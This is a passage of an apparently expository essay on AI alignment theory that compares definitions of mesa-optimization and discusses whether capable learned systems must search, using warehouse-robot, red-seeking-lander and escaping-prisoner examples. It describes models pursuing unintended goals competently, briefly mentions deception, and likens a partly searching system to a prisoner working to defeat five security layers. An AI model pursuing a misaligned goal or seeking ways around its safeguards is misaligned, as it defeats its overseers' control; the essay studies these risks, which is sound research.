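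*Optimisation* (2026) makes a related distinction between behaviour guided by predictions of how to achieve an outcome and behaviour that some process selected because it achieves the outcome. The planning controller's behaviour is the first kind, and the dispatching controller's is the second. Both controllers can be very good at delivering parcels, which is enough for Demski's first definition.

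Mikulik has also moved somewhat toward this view. More than a year after writing a shorter account of mesa-optimization, he recommended it as a complement to the original, partly because it emphasizes the mechanism of optimization less.

### Does this cover every competent policy?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion below *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that the definition of a mesa-controller includes any highly competent policy, and asked whether the term was just a synonym for "capable". He preferred the term "competent policy", noting that some competent policies search, some learn, some do both and some do neither.

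This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the term to classify controllers, and Ngo's wording at least makes it obvious. If all three warehouse controllers deliver the parcels, all three are mesa-controllers, and calling them that adds no information.

Demski replied by narrowing the definition to exclude systems that are "totally myopic", meaning roughly that they don't aim at anything beyond their immediate output. A totally myopic system could be very good at answering questions, and could even be misaligned, without systematically steering the world in any direction. But he wasn't sure how to define total myopia and thought there might be several reasonable ways.

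The choice matters for the warehouse robot. One option is to look at how far ahead training counted rewards. The scoring controller's 0.81 for opening the door depended on a discount factor of 0.9 per call. With a discount factor of 0, only immediate reward counts, so all four calls at the door score 0 and opening it scores no higher than the others. A controller trained this way seems to be the kind of system Demski wants to exclude.

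However, engineers could also give the robot an immediate reward of 1 for each correct call, including opening the door. Opening the door would then score 1 even with a discount factor of 0, and the robot would still collect its parcel. Its behaviour would be as far-sighted as that of a robot trained with a discount factor of 0.9, even though its training counted only immediate rewards.

Judging the controller by what it computes doesn't work well either. A dispatching controller considers only the current situation, so it would count as myopic even if it reliably moved parcels across the building.

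The robot's calls build on one another, unlike the question-answering system's. Opening the door lets the robot reach the shelf, and reaching the shelf lets it pick up the parcel. If total myopia means the absence of this kind of cumulative effect, all three controllers still count as mesa-controllers, but the question-answering system does not. This reading fits Demski's stated reason for the exclusion, which was about steering the world, but the category is still very broad.

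### Convergence despite disturbance

"Steers effectively" is also vague. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a more exact account of steering. It defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve from any of a large set of configurations (the basin of attraction) toward a much smaller set (the target configurations), even when something disturbs it along the way.

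His first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it by gradient descent. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program still reaches the right answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if you changed one of its central variables like this.

The definition covers many things that don't compute anything. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, because it rolls to the bottom wherever you put it and returns if you push it. A growing tree is another, and is robust enough to regrow after someone cuts it off at the base. Billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

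Flint's definition also excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If you move a water molecule outside, it has no tendency to go back in.

In the warehouse example, the system is the robot, the parcel and the building, and the target configurations are those with the parcel at the loading bay. We can test the system by pushing the robot into the wrong aisle, shutting a door it has just opened, or taking the parcel out of its gripper and putting it back on the shelf. A dispatching controller looks up its next call afresh every time a module stops, so it recovers from each of these disturbances if it has a suitable row for the new situation. If it recovers often enough, the warehouse is an optimizing system.

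Planning doesn't guarantee a better result. A robot could evaluate all 64 sequences, pick the best, and then carry out its three calls without checking the state again. If someone shut the door after the first call, the robot would drive into it. It would meet the 2019 definition because it searches over an explicit objective, but it would be less robust than the dispatcher. A planner that makes a new plan after every call avoids this problem and may also cope with situations that the dispatcher has no row for.

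Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree. If a robot helps the ball down the valley, the ball can also get past a barrier, so the system tolerates more kinds of disturbance than it would with gravity alone. No particular number of rows therefore marks the point at which a dispatching controller turns the warehouse into an optimizing system.

He also rates systems on how easily one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it optimizes, and on whether a tiny physical change would give the system a new target. A robot moving a vase scores high on both because we can tell the robot from the vase, and changing a few memory registers could send the vase somewhere else. A tree has no separate part that does the optimizing, and giving its leaves a new shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

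This view leaves open whether the *controller* is an optimizer, and Flint thinks such questions often have no answer. He compares asking whether Filan's liver is an optimizer to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". On his account, we should ask only whether the whole system converges. That avoids the dispute about whether to classify the controller or the robot, but anyone who wants to know what training put inside the controller needs a different definition.

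A review published with Flint's post points out that the definition is essentially that of an attractor, a standard concept in dynamical systems, and that it leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without being told in advance which one it is in. Without that condition, a theory of "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different solutions. A dispatching controller may do well in the warehouse where it was trained and badly in a building with a different layout. That would count against it under the reviewer's condition, even if it wouldn't under Flint's definition.

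### A represented goal without search

The other definition Demski takes seriously is narrower. It requires a model to represent its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and to combine the two to plan. A slightly more general version requires only an explicitly represented objective, with or without a world-model.

One can combine the two kinds of knowledge without searching, and Demski mentions calculus-like methods as an example. Suppose the robot has to choose where to wait in an aisle, with the loading bay at 0 metres and a busy shelf at 60 metres. Its knowledge of the world consists of the positions $p_i$ of these two places. Its knowledge of the goal consists of weights $w_i$ for how important it is to be near each one, say 3 for the bay and 1 for the shelf. It should wait at the point $x$ that minimizes

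$$\sum_i w_i (x - p_i)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{3 \times 0 + 1 \times 60}{4} = 15 \text{ metres}.$$

A robot with this formula never has to consider any other waiting point, but we can still change its goal and its facts independently. If we reverse the weights, it waits at 45 metres. If we keep the original weights and move the shelf to 40 metres, it waits at 10 metres. A robot that had only memorized "15 metres" would need new training in both cases.

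The goal in this example is only partly explicit, because the robot stores the weights but the preference for small squared distances is built into the formula. So "explicitly represented" is probably a matter of degree too.

Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, suggests representing a goal as a goal-model, which would be the same type of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be. We could then talk about the distance between a belief and a goal and about moving toward the goal, which Ngo says a utility function doesn't allow. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 is a very simple case, with a distance of 3 degrees to close and no alternatives to compare. Ngo calls the idea fairly inchoate, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

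The planning controller represents a goal, since it tests predicted states against one. The scoring controller probably doesn't, because its objective is at best implicit in its scores.

A dispatching controller may or may not store its goal separately from its other knowledge. Suppose the robot is holding a parcel that has to go to one of ten places. The robot should drive to that place if it is somewhere else, and put the parcel down if it is already there. One possible controller has two rows for each place, or 20 in all. Another stores the destination in a single memory slot and has only two rows, "if not at the stored destination, drive to it" and "if at the stored destination, put the parcel down". The two controllers behave identically, and neither searches, but only the second keeps its goal separate.

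The two controllers fail differently. Suppose the 20-row controller's row for driving to bay 3 mistakenly contains the location of the rubbish skip. The robot takes the parcel to the skip and then gets stuck, because the row for putting it down only applies at bay 3. Parcels for the other nine places arrive normally. If the two-row controller's memory slot contains the skip's location instead, the robot drives to the skip and puts the parcel down there, because both rows now serve the same wrong goal.

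This is close to Demski's reason for thinking that a represented goal may be the critical property. He argues that if a model hasn't compressed its strategies around an objective, one misaligned behaviour gives us little reason to expect another in the same direction, and so little reason to expect the model to be very capable at pursuing the wrong goal. He adds that a system without a represented goal doesn't really "have" a misaligned goal in a mechanistic sense. The separation also matters for his account of deception, because training could improve the world knowledge of a model with this separation while leaving its goal unchanged.

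Even so, Demski doesn't think these arguments are strong enough to justify replacing mesa-control as the general thing to prevent. He suggests that a definition based on a represented goal might be more practical, because researchers may be able to build a successful theory around it.

A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A plant steers effectively but has no apparent target represented anywhere. A robot with a stored destination and a badly wrong map represents a goal but rarely achieves it. One commenter on Demski's post expected the definitions to agree for very capable systems, because becoming highly competent at a complex goal probably requires representing it, or at least understanding it. The two dispatching controllers give some support to this. With ten destinations, the controller without a memory slot needs 20 rows, which is manageable. With a thousand,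 it needs 2,000, and training has to get every one of them right, while the other controller still needs only two.

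## The switch-case argument: the same failures without search

Demski wanted "mesa-optimizer" to cover models that steer without searching. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same online discussions, had earlier proposed framing the problem without reference to mesa-optimizers. His *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) reads the definition by Hubinger and colleagues strictly and argues that it leaves out systems that could fail in the same way as mesa-optimizers.

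Barnett also argued that most human optimization is implicit, even though humans are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers, with evolution as the base optimizer. He suspected that the brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most, because heuristics rule out most options before any comparison starts. A commenter answered that some human optimization is explicit, such as when someone tries to get out of debt.

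His other argument concerned a small neural network playing a game in which going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning reward. The network needs only the heuristic of moving towards a key if it sees one and following the wall otherwise. It selects something only at its last step, when it outputs the highest-scoring action. An observer might still think it was searching for ways to get more keys.

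Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which he took from Hjalmar Wijk. It means that a system trained on one objective does something else when deployed, with results so bad that the people who deployed it would rather it had failed completely. The definition doesn't mention search or goals. Wei Dai, another participant, asked for a realistic example without a mesa-optimizer, and Barnett wrote one up in January 2020.

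### The red-seeking lander

Barnett's example is a "switch-case agent", named after a programming construct that runs a different piece of code in each case. The agent repeats one loop. It observes the world, recognizes which state it is in, and runs the action sequence for that state:

$$\pi(s) = A_i \quad \text{if } s \in S_i,$$

where $S_i$ is a set of situations that the agent treats alike and $A_i$ is the matching sequence. This is a dispatching controller whose modules are fixed sequences of actions. It doesn't rank anything by an internal objective, so Barnett concluded that it doesn't search.

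He then imagined training such an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. The real landing pad is the ground between two flags, but in training the pad is also always red, and the agent learns to use the colour. Its program might look like this:

| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

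The stronger thruster pushes the lander towards the red ground. If something knocks the lander off course to the right, the red ground is now to its left, so the first row applies and the lander corrects itself. On a moon where the pads are blue and a crater is red, it steers into the crater and corrects itself just as well along the way.

On a moon with no red ground, none of the three rows applies, so the lander, as written, fires neither thruster and falls. Mikulik expected this kind of breakdown from controllers without search, but the red crater shows that they don't always fail this way. Whether the lander fails competently or breaks down depends on whether the new place contains the feature that its rows respond to.

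Barnett admitted that landing safely in the wrong crater is hardly a catastrophe, and suggested imagining a lunar vehicle that drives into the crater when it should stop and wait for instructions. His example is also a thought experiment, although researchers have since trained game-playing agents that competently pursue the wrong thing.

Barnett thought it was anthropomorphic to say that the lander is mistaken about where the pad is, because it located the red ground correctly and we could equally say that it has the wrong goal. He therefore didn't expect more knowledge to correct its behavior. A better camera would help a warehouse robot that misreads a label in bad light, but it would only help the lander hit the crater more precisely. One commenter thought that if both descriptions work equally well, we may be reading the goal into the lander too.

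On AXRP, Hubinger gave an example similar to the maze with red doors, in which a model learns to head for a green arrow because the arrow marked the exit in training. He has written elsewhere that this example shows how an agent can remain capable while pursuing an unintended goal, even if it isn't obviously searching. Barnett and Hubinger therefore agree that the failure doesn't require search, but they disagree about whether a system could become dangerously capable without it.

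### Giving the loop powerful subroutines

The three-row lander is too simple to be dangerous, so Barnett extended the example. He imagined an agent with the same outer loop and a vast collection of subroutines, such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris". The loop still only recognizes a state and runs the matching subroutines, so the agent is a controller that configures very capable modules.

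Barnett saw no fundamental barrier to such an agent becoming highly competent, since its subroutines can be arbitrarily complicated. Some of them could search, which would remove the advantage that searching agents would otherwise have over it. But if the loop misidentifies the situation, it calls the wrong subroutine, which then carries out the wrong task even if it searches well.

Barnett's argument is stronger on where the error can be than on competence. A loop could hold enough well-chosen rows, but training wouldn't necessarily find them. The robot's table sent parcels to the rubbish skip, yet engineers could check the route planner's objective and find nothing wrong with it.

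A commenter objected that computing the fastest route to Paris does involve search, and wrote a loop of his own in reply. In his loop, an agent cries and flails if it is in pain, and moves forward and grins if an attractive mate is straight ahead. In all other cases, it searches for the action that leads to the most expected grandchildren. He said this agent is hardly different, as far as optimization is concerned, from one without the first two rules.

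Barnett replied that the search in his example was only a tool, and that the misaligned part was the outer loop. The commenter agreed that he had misunderstood Barnett to be describing agents that contain no search at all.

His loop is still a useful comparison because the two agents get their goals from different places. One agent's goal, the number of grandchildren, is a criterion inside its subroutine. That subroutine handles nearly every situation, so this is a searching agent with two reflexes added. The other's goal, "Paris", is an input that the loop supplies, as the table supplied the warehouse robot's destinations.

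The commenter also set a condition that is easy to overlook. In an example without search, the subroutines must not add up to a search over actions when the agent calls them in its usual order. Suppose the warehouse robot has one module that predicts how long a route will take and another that compares two numbers. Its table might contain these rows:

- At a closed door, predict the time through this door.
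- With one prediction stored, predict the time through the side door.
- With two predictions stored, compare them.
- With a comparison stored, take the faster route.

Each step is a plain lookup, but the four together are a small search, because the controller predicts outcomes and compares them over the four calls. If we read one row at a time, we would misclassify the controller as a dispatcher, so we have to look at everything it does between one movement and the next.

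Another commenter mentioned ants, which may or may not search individually. A colony does search, through the combined behaviour of many ants, and its search can go wrong in a way that isn't obvious from the rules each ant follows. For example, the ants sometimes walk in a circle, which biologists call a death spiral.

### An objective set by a switch

Hubinger described the agent with subroutines as "just optimization where the objective is determined by a switch statement". He found this kind of optimization plausible and thought it fitted the mesa-optimization framework, so he didn't see the agent as a counterexample. He granted that simple agents like the lander can keep their abilities while pursuing the wrong thing. But he thought a system would need optimization for its abilities to be robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain".

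Barnett asked how a switch could determine an objective. Suppose someone is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could say that this person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and of being a lawyer in worlds where it lands tails. Barnett found this unnatural and suggested simply saying that the person follows a switch.

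His example can be read in two ways that predict different behaviour. Suppose the person would succeed in becoming a doctor 60% of the time and a lawyer 90% of the time. If a single objective gives 1 point for "heads and doctor" or "tails and lawyer", a fair coin yields an expected score of

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.75.$$

A coin that always lands tails yields 0.9. This gives someone maximizing the score a reason to rig the coin, but not someone following the instruction, because for them the coin only determines what to aim for. Barnett is right to distrust the first description.

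Hubinger needs only the second, in which the switch picks an objective and a search then pursues it:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U_{k(s)}(a),$$

where $k(s)$ is the case that applies in state $s$ and $U_{k(s)}$ is the objective for that case. This does predict new behaviour. If the coin lands heads and one medical school rejects the applicant, we can expect an application to another, even though the instruction doesn't mention rejections. It doesn't predict anything for a coin that lands on its edge.

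Hubinger answered that piecewise objectives like this are "quite reasonable and natural". He saw no reason why an objective should vary smoothly from one situation to the next. He also argued that a switch is fairly easy to interpret and that most of the difficult work is still in the optimization.

Barnett then replied that one can give anything an objective in this way. A calculator, for example, maximizes the probability of whatever outputs its source code produces. Such an objective is as empty as the bottle cap's, because we can't write it down without knowing what the system does in every situation.

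The two men then agreed to continue by video call, so the written exchange has no conclusion. But their examples suggest that a piecewise objective is informative if we can work it out from some of a system's behaviour and then use it to predict the rest correctly. If every new situation needs a new piece, the objective only restates the program.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses a table with two rows, one sending undamaged parcels to the loading bay and the other sending damaged ones to the repair desk, and passes each destination to a module that plans the delivery. After watching it for a day, we could predict that it will use the side door when a pallet blocks the main one, even if this has never happened before. Hubinger's description fits this robot well. If the table instead had a separate row for every combination of parcel, door and aisle, each with a fixed sequence of movements, the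 robot would need a separate row to use the side door. We could still call the rows together an objective, but we would have to read them to know what the robot will do.

The lander is somewhere in between. The objective "get above red ground" summarizes its steering well but is a poor guide to the rest of its behavior. From that objective, we can correctly predict that the lander will recover from a knock, but not what it will do if a tall rock stands between it and the crater. A system that searched for ways to reach red ground would fly around the rock, while this lander has no row for rocks and flies straight on.

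### Finding the objective inside a network

Barnett cared about the description because it matters for transparency tools, which researchers use to find out what a network is computing. He thought a tool built on the assumption that the network searches for ways to score well on a well-defined objective would fail on his agents, especially if their conditions were deeply nested and repeated inside a more complicated loop. Hubinger expected a fixed switch to be manageable, because researchers would only need to understand the simple heuristics that choose between cases.

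Hubinger's optimism seems justified if the switch is small and researchers can read its conditions. Barnett's lander program is easy to understand because he wrote "red" in it. In a trained network, a researcher might find a part that activates over landing pads and label it "landing pad detected". That label would fit the training data perfectly. The switch and the objective of landing on the pad would both look correct, but the lander would still steer into a red crater. To notice the problem, the researcher would have to test the detector on red ground without flags and on flagged ground of another colour.

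Hubinger was more worried about agents whose objective changes in a feedback loop with their own optimization. With a fixed switch, the current state determines the objective. In the case that worried him, the result of one search helps to determine the objective of the next. If $g_t$ is the objective at step $t$ and $p_t$ the plan that the agent finds for it, then

$$p_t = \arg\max_p U_{g_t}(p), \qquad g_{t+1} = h(s_{t+1}, p_t),$$

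where $h$ is the rule that picks the next objective.

Suppose the warehouse robot finds that even its best delivery plan takes more than five minutes, so it switches to clearing the aisle. Its best plan for that requires a trolley, so it switches to fetching one. A researcher may understand the rule $h$ completely and still not know what the robot will be pursuing ten steps later, because that depends on ten plans it hasn't made yet. An error in the robot's model of the warehouse could change its objective as well as its route. Hubinger noted that such a recursion could be many layers deep, and that humans seem to work this way, so AI systems might too.

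This is different from a switch that merely responds to what the robot has done. If the robot goes to charge whenever its battery falls below 20%, its earlier driving affects when it switches, but we can still tell which objective applies by reading the battery level.

Hubinger said that even in the recursive case, the agent would get its robust abilities from search. Barnett argues that the mistake can be outside the search. Both claims can be true of the same controller, and both are probably true of the agent with subroutines.

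### How much search matters

Hubinger counts people as mesa-optimizers although they search only some of the time. A commenter on Barnett's 2019 post showed why occasional search can matter by comparing three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol reads and socializes, and would leave only if she happened to find an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape.

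Bob's daily life is 96% the same as Carol's, but the security risk he poses is much closer to Alice's. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five fail together by chance, with a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Bob will look for a way to make them all fail at once. The commenter concluded that we should ask whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains *any* appreciable part of a system's behaviour. By this standard, a switch-case agent with a hundred harmless rows and one row that starts a search in pursuit of a bad goal is a serious risk.

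Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition of a mesa-optimizer, because a system's abilities can generalize when its objective doesn't. But the choice of solution often does. Researchers using the 2019 definition might look for the mesa-objective in a network's weights, and Shah didn't expect this to work on systems like Bob.

Shah distinguished three possible worries. The most general is that a trained system generalizes badly in some arbitrary way. The most specific is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. He worried about a case between these, in which the system can sensibly be described as pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on, whatever its internals look like. He thought *Risks from Learned Optimization* led most of its readers to worry about the most specific case.

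In the newsletter, Shah called it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers as the 2019 paper defines them. He agreed with Barnett that a powerful agent could be following heuristics, but said that people with other intuitions hadn't found the switch-case post convincing. Shah also noted that Barnett wrote the 2019 post right after they talked, so his support isn't independent evidence for Barnett's view.

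In a comment on Flint's account of optimizing systems, Shah also argued that if deep learning leads to human-level AI, it will do so by producing a system that itself optimizes. This sounds like the opposite view, but optimizing in Flint's account means reliably reaching a target despite disturbances. Shah added that "search" and "mesa-objective" are less natural notions on that approach, which he considered an advantage.

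Hubinger also replied to the 2019 post, saying he thought that all the models he was most worried about do search in some meaningful sense, at least as much as humans do, but that he was "definitely uncertain". He said that this could help a lot if true, because researchers might be able to separate such models into parts, by design or with transparency tools. Barnett objected that this makes researchers rely too much on the wrong model of a system when they choose a safety method. If a network has no explicit objective, they could spend a long time looking for one.

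*Context-dependent consequentialism*, a later discussion, allows for both kinds of system. A consequentialist system chooses actions for their predicted results, and the discussion suggests that one system can do this more in some areas than in others. It might look ahead explicitly to choose chess moves, but repeat jokes it has heard without regard to their effect. A controller with many modules could easily work this way. It might compare predicted delivery times to pick a route, but look up what to do with a damaged parcel.

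## Whether recombining modules can replace search

The strict definition of a mesa-optimizer leaves out little that matters if Hubinger is right that the most worrying models all search. But if Barnett is right that good enough subroutines can make up for a controller's lack of search, the definition misses some very capable systems whose controllers only recombine modules.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives two reasons to expect search in capable systems. Training can't prepare a system for every task in advance, and a search procedure may be the most compact way to store a complicated policy.

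### Dividing the work between training and use

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. The warehouse robot has 64 possible sequences of three calls, so picking one takes six bits. Those bits can come from training, if it produces a robot that already makes the right calls, or from the robot comparing sequences as it works.

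Their model describes an environment with $N$ task instances, each of which requires a completely distinct policy. Training applies $P$ bits in total. The trained system applies $x$ bits to each instance when it acts, and producing a system that can do this costs training $f(x)$ bits. Training spends the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits on tuning the system's policies, and has to divide them among all $N$ instances. The $x$ bits don't have to be divided, because the system can apply all of them to whichever instance it is facing. If training settles on the amount of search that gives each instance the most optimization, that amount is

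$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } P - f(x) \ge 0.$$

The paper doesn't put numbers into this formula. As an example, let $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so each extra bit of search takes more optimization to learn than the last. The best $x$ is then $N/2$, which gives each instance $1000/N + N/4$ bits, compared with $1000/N$ without search.

| Task instances $N$ | Best $x$ | Total with search | Total without search |
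|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 + 5 = 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 + 20 = 35 | 25 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.7 + 30 = 31.7 | 16.7 |

With ten instances, learning to search barely raises the total. With 40, it raises the total by 40%, and with 60, by 90%. Above about 63 instances, the ideal amount of search would push $x^2$ past its limit of 1,000. The total is then highest when all training goes into search and none into tuning policies.

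Using $x^2$ favors search because the first few bits require almost nothing from training. Elsewhere in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues say that training might have to assemble a significant part of a search algorithm before performance improves at all. We can represent this by adding a fixed requirement of 400 bits for any search. With 40 instances, the best total with search then falls to 25 bits, the same as without search. With ten instances, it falls to 62.5 bits, far below the 100 bits that training could supply by tuning alone.

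*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that $f(x)$ doesn't depend on $N$, because a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. A commenter on the forum version called this "blatantly false", since practical search algorithms rely on knowledge of their domain. A co-author agreed that the two aren't completely independent, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need, and less in how hard it is to learn to optimize.

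### What shared modules change

Another commenter questioned whether each instance needs a completely distinct policy. GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy, predicting text. The commenter wasn't sure how far this objection went, but it applies directly to a controller with shared modules.

Suppose the warehouse has ten shelves and four loading bays, which makes 40 possible deliveries. If each delivery needed its own policy, $N$ would be 40 and search would raise the total from 25 to 35 bits. But the controller can store the bay in a memory slot and pass it to the driving module, so one policy covers all four bays. Training then tunes only ten policies, each of which gets 100 bits without search and 2.5 more with it. If the controller also stores the shelf in a slot, a single policy covers all 40 deliveries, and search adds 0.25 bits to the 1,000 it gets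 without search.

The robot still makes 40 different deliveries, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to how much training gains from search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that $N$ is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. For a configuring controller, the gain depends on how many different ways of combining the modules the tasks require.

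That number can still be large. Suppose the robot is in a long aisle and has to visit shelves 4 and 15 metres to its right and 5 metres to its left. A controller that always drives to the nearest remaining shelf travels 4 + 9 + 20 = 33 metres. Going left first takes 5 + 9 + 11 = 25 metres. A planning controller would find this route by comparing the six possible orders.

A better rule would also find the shortest route. In a single aisle, the shortest route always goes to the nearer end first and then to the other. Training could store this rule, and the robot would never need to compare routes. In a warehouse with many aisles, however, nobody knows a simple rule that always gives the shortest route, and ten shelves can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders. A rule might still give routes that are short enough, so whether the robot needs search also depends on how short its routes have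 to be.

One commenter in the forum discussion claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another replied with a game designed to have no useful heuristics. In the one-player version, the game starts with a random string, and on each of ten turns the player adds "A" or "B" to it. SHA-256, a function whose outputs are practically unpredictable, then scrambles the string. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. About half of the 1,024 possible sequences win, but the practical way to find one is to try them. A controller with two perfect modules, "add A" and "add B", would have no basis for choosing between them.

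The commenter accepted this example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but couldn't yet define them. Recombining modules suits most warehouse tasks better than it suits this game, because actions such as opening a door have much the same effect every time.

Chess is harder to classify. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a trained network with a built-in tree search. One of the 2019 authors believed that the network alone plays chess at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman. The commenter expected that a larger network with more training would close the gap using heuristics. The author suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more. Playing strength alone can't settle this disagreement.

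Hubinger and colleagues also suggest building many narrow AI services instead of one general system, because training on restricted tasks is less likely to produce mesa-optimizers. In a modular robot, this argument applies more strongly to the modules than to the controller. A door-opening module handles only doors, but the controller has to handle every order, so any remaining pressure to learn search falls mainly on the controller.

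### Short programs and limited compute

The 2019 paper's other argument is that training tends to favour simple models, and search can be a compact substitute for a long list of correct actions. For example, a path through a maze with 5,000 left-or-right choices takes 5,000 bits to store. A general maze-solving program that takes 2,000 bits would be a shorter way to store the path, even if training only uses that one maze.

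This is a good argument against memorizing, but modules also compress a policy. If a maze repeats the same winding corridor 50 times, a controller can store the corridor once and call it 50 times. The paper describes a mesa-optimizer as one example of a compressed policy, so a compressed policy need not be a mesa-optimizer.

*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) disputes that training favours short programs. It uses "search" to mean evaluating several candidates and returning the best. Human programmers like short programs because their time is worth more than computer time. If compute were unlimited, the shortest solution would usually be some form of search. The essay's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order.

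A neural network has a fixed amount of compute for each decision. The essay's example allows 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent optimizes for whatever works best within these limits. Compute used to evaluate candidates is unavailable for running a better direct policy.

Memory alone would limit how far ahead the warehouse robot could search. If each predicted state takes 100 bytes, 100 kilobytes can hold 1,000 of them. Looking four calls ahead produces 4⁴ = 256 final states, which fit, but looking five ahead produces 1,024, which is too many. The robot could save memory by exploring one branch at a time, but it has only 50 steps. A direct policy has to choose only one call for the current state, so it can use the whole budget for that choice.

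These limits are less strict for a system that can store intermediate results and continue working from them, which is why Hubinger and colleagues expect this kind of memory to favour mesa-optimization. A robot that can run its network a hundred times before moving has a hundred times as many steps. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering get extra computation in a similar way, so the essay's limit on computation fits them less well than it fits a network that must answer in one pass.

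According to the essay, training might still produce search for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Researchers have since found planning inside some trained networks. The essay's argument also doesn't rule out other kinds of optimization. Gradient descent might favour control, and even hierarchical control, in which one controller sets targets for others. A controller that sets a driving module's destination is a simple case of this, so the essay gives some reason to expect controllers that configure modules.

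John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the essay's definition of search is too narrow. He defines search as a process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. In his view, listing actions and evaluating their consequences is only the brute-force version. Skilled people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and he counts this as search too. The essay's author objected that Wentworth's definition would also include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without trying candidate solutions.

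On Wentworth's definition, recombining modules could hardly replace search, because a controller that did it well enough would itself be searching. If the robot could accept any reasonable goal and assemble modules to achieve it, Wentworth would presumably call it a search process even if it never compared two plans. The robot with a stored destination doesn't qualify, since driving to different places is only one kind of problem. But his definition doesn't require the planning controller's loop of predicting and comparing, so an argument from it that capable systems must search doesn't show that they must contain such a loop.

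### When adding search makes performance worse

If search were always an improvement, we would have little reason to expect a training process with enough resources for it to stop at direct policies. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when engineers add search to a system that already works well without it.

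The researchers compared two methods for controlling simulated bodies, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 searches before each action. It predicts the results of 512 candidate action sequences over three time steps, refines the candidates over six rounds, and carries out the first action of the sequence it selects. MR.Q also learns to predict what will happen, but only to improve its internal representations. It chooses actions directly with a trained policy network. The two methods are similar enough that the researchers could add the same search procedure to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2.

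Search made MR.Q worse on 16 of 17 tasks but improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of them. The measurements don't support attributing this difference to worse predictions by MR.Q. On walker-run, a running task, the two methods had almost the same error in predicting the value of a plan (12.5 and 12.2), but search lowered MR.Q's score by 263 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 158. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, MR.Q's error was only about a tenth of TD-MPC2's, but search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

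Chang and colleagues trace much of the problem to overestimated values. Looking three steps ahead isn't enough to see how a task will end, so the search relies on a learned value function to estimate later rewards. This function learns to evaluate the policy network's actions, but the search picks different actions, for which the estimates are less reliable. Because the search looks for the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

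Their solution was to train ten value functions and use the lowest score. Suppose all ten score an ordinary route through the warehouse between 0.78 and 0.82, but their scores for a strange shortcut range from 0.3 to 0.95. A robot using only the function that gives the shortcut 0.95 would take the shortcut. If it uses the lowest score for each route, it takes the ordinary one, which gets 0.78 while the shortcut gets 0.3.

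The researchers tested their modified method, MRS.Q, on over 50 tasks. In the table, they scored the Gym tasks relative to an older method and divided the other scores by 1,000.

| Benchmark | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with search added | MRS.Q, search and ten value functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
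| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Plain search helped on humanoids with hands, so it wasn't harmful everywhere. With the fix, search beat the original MR.Q on three of the four benchmarks. When the researchers reduced the ten value functions in MRS.Q to two, its score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on humanoids with hands. This supports their overestimation explanation, at least for those tasks. The same change lowered the score by only 0.04 on the Control Suite, so overestimation seems to matter less there.

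They also show that search can fail even if every prediction and value is perfect. Imagine a corridor where one of ten actions moves an agent forward and the other nine trap it permanently. The only reward is at the end. An agent that tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions has about a 63% chance of finding one that avoids the traps:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10^3}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

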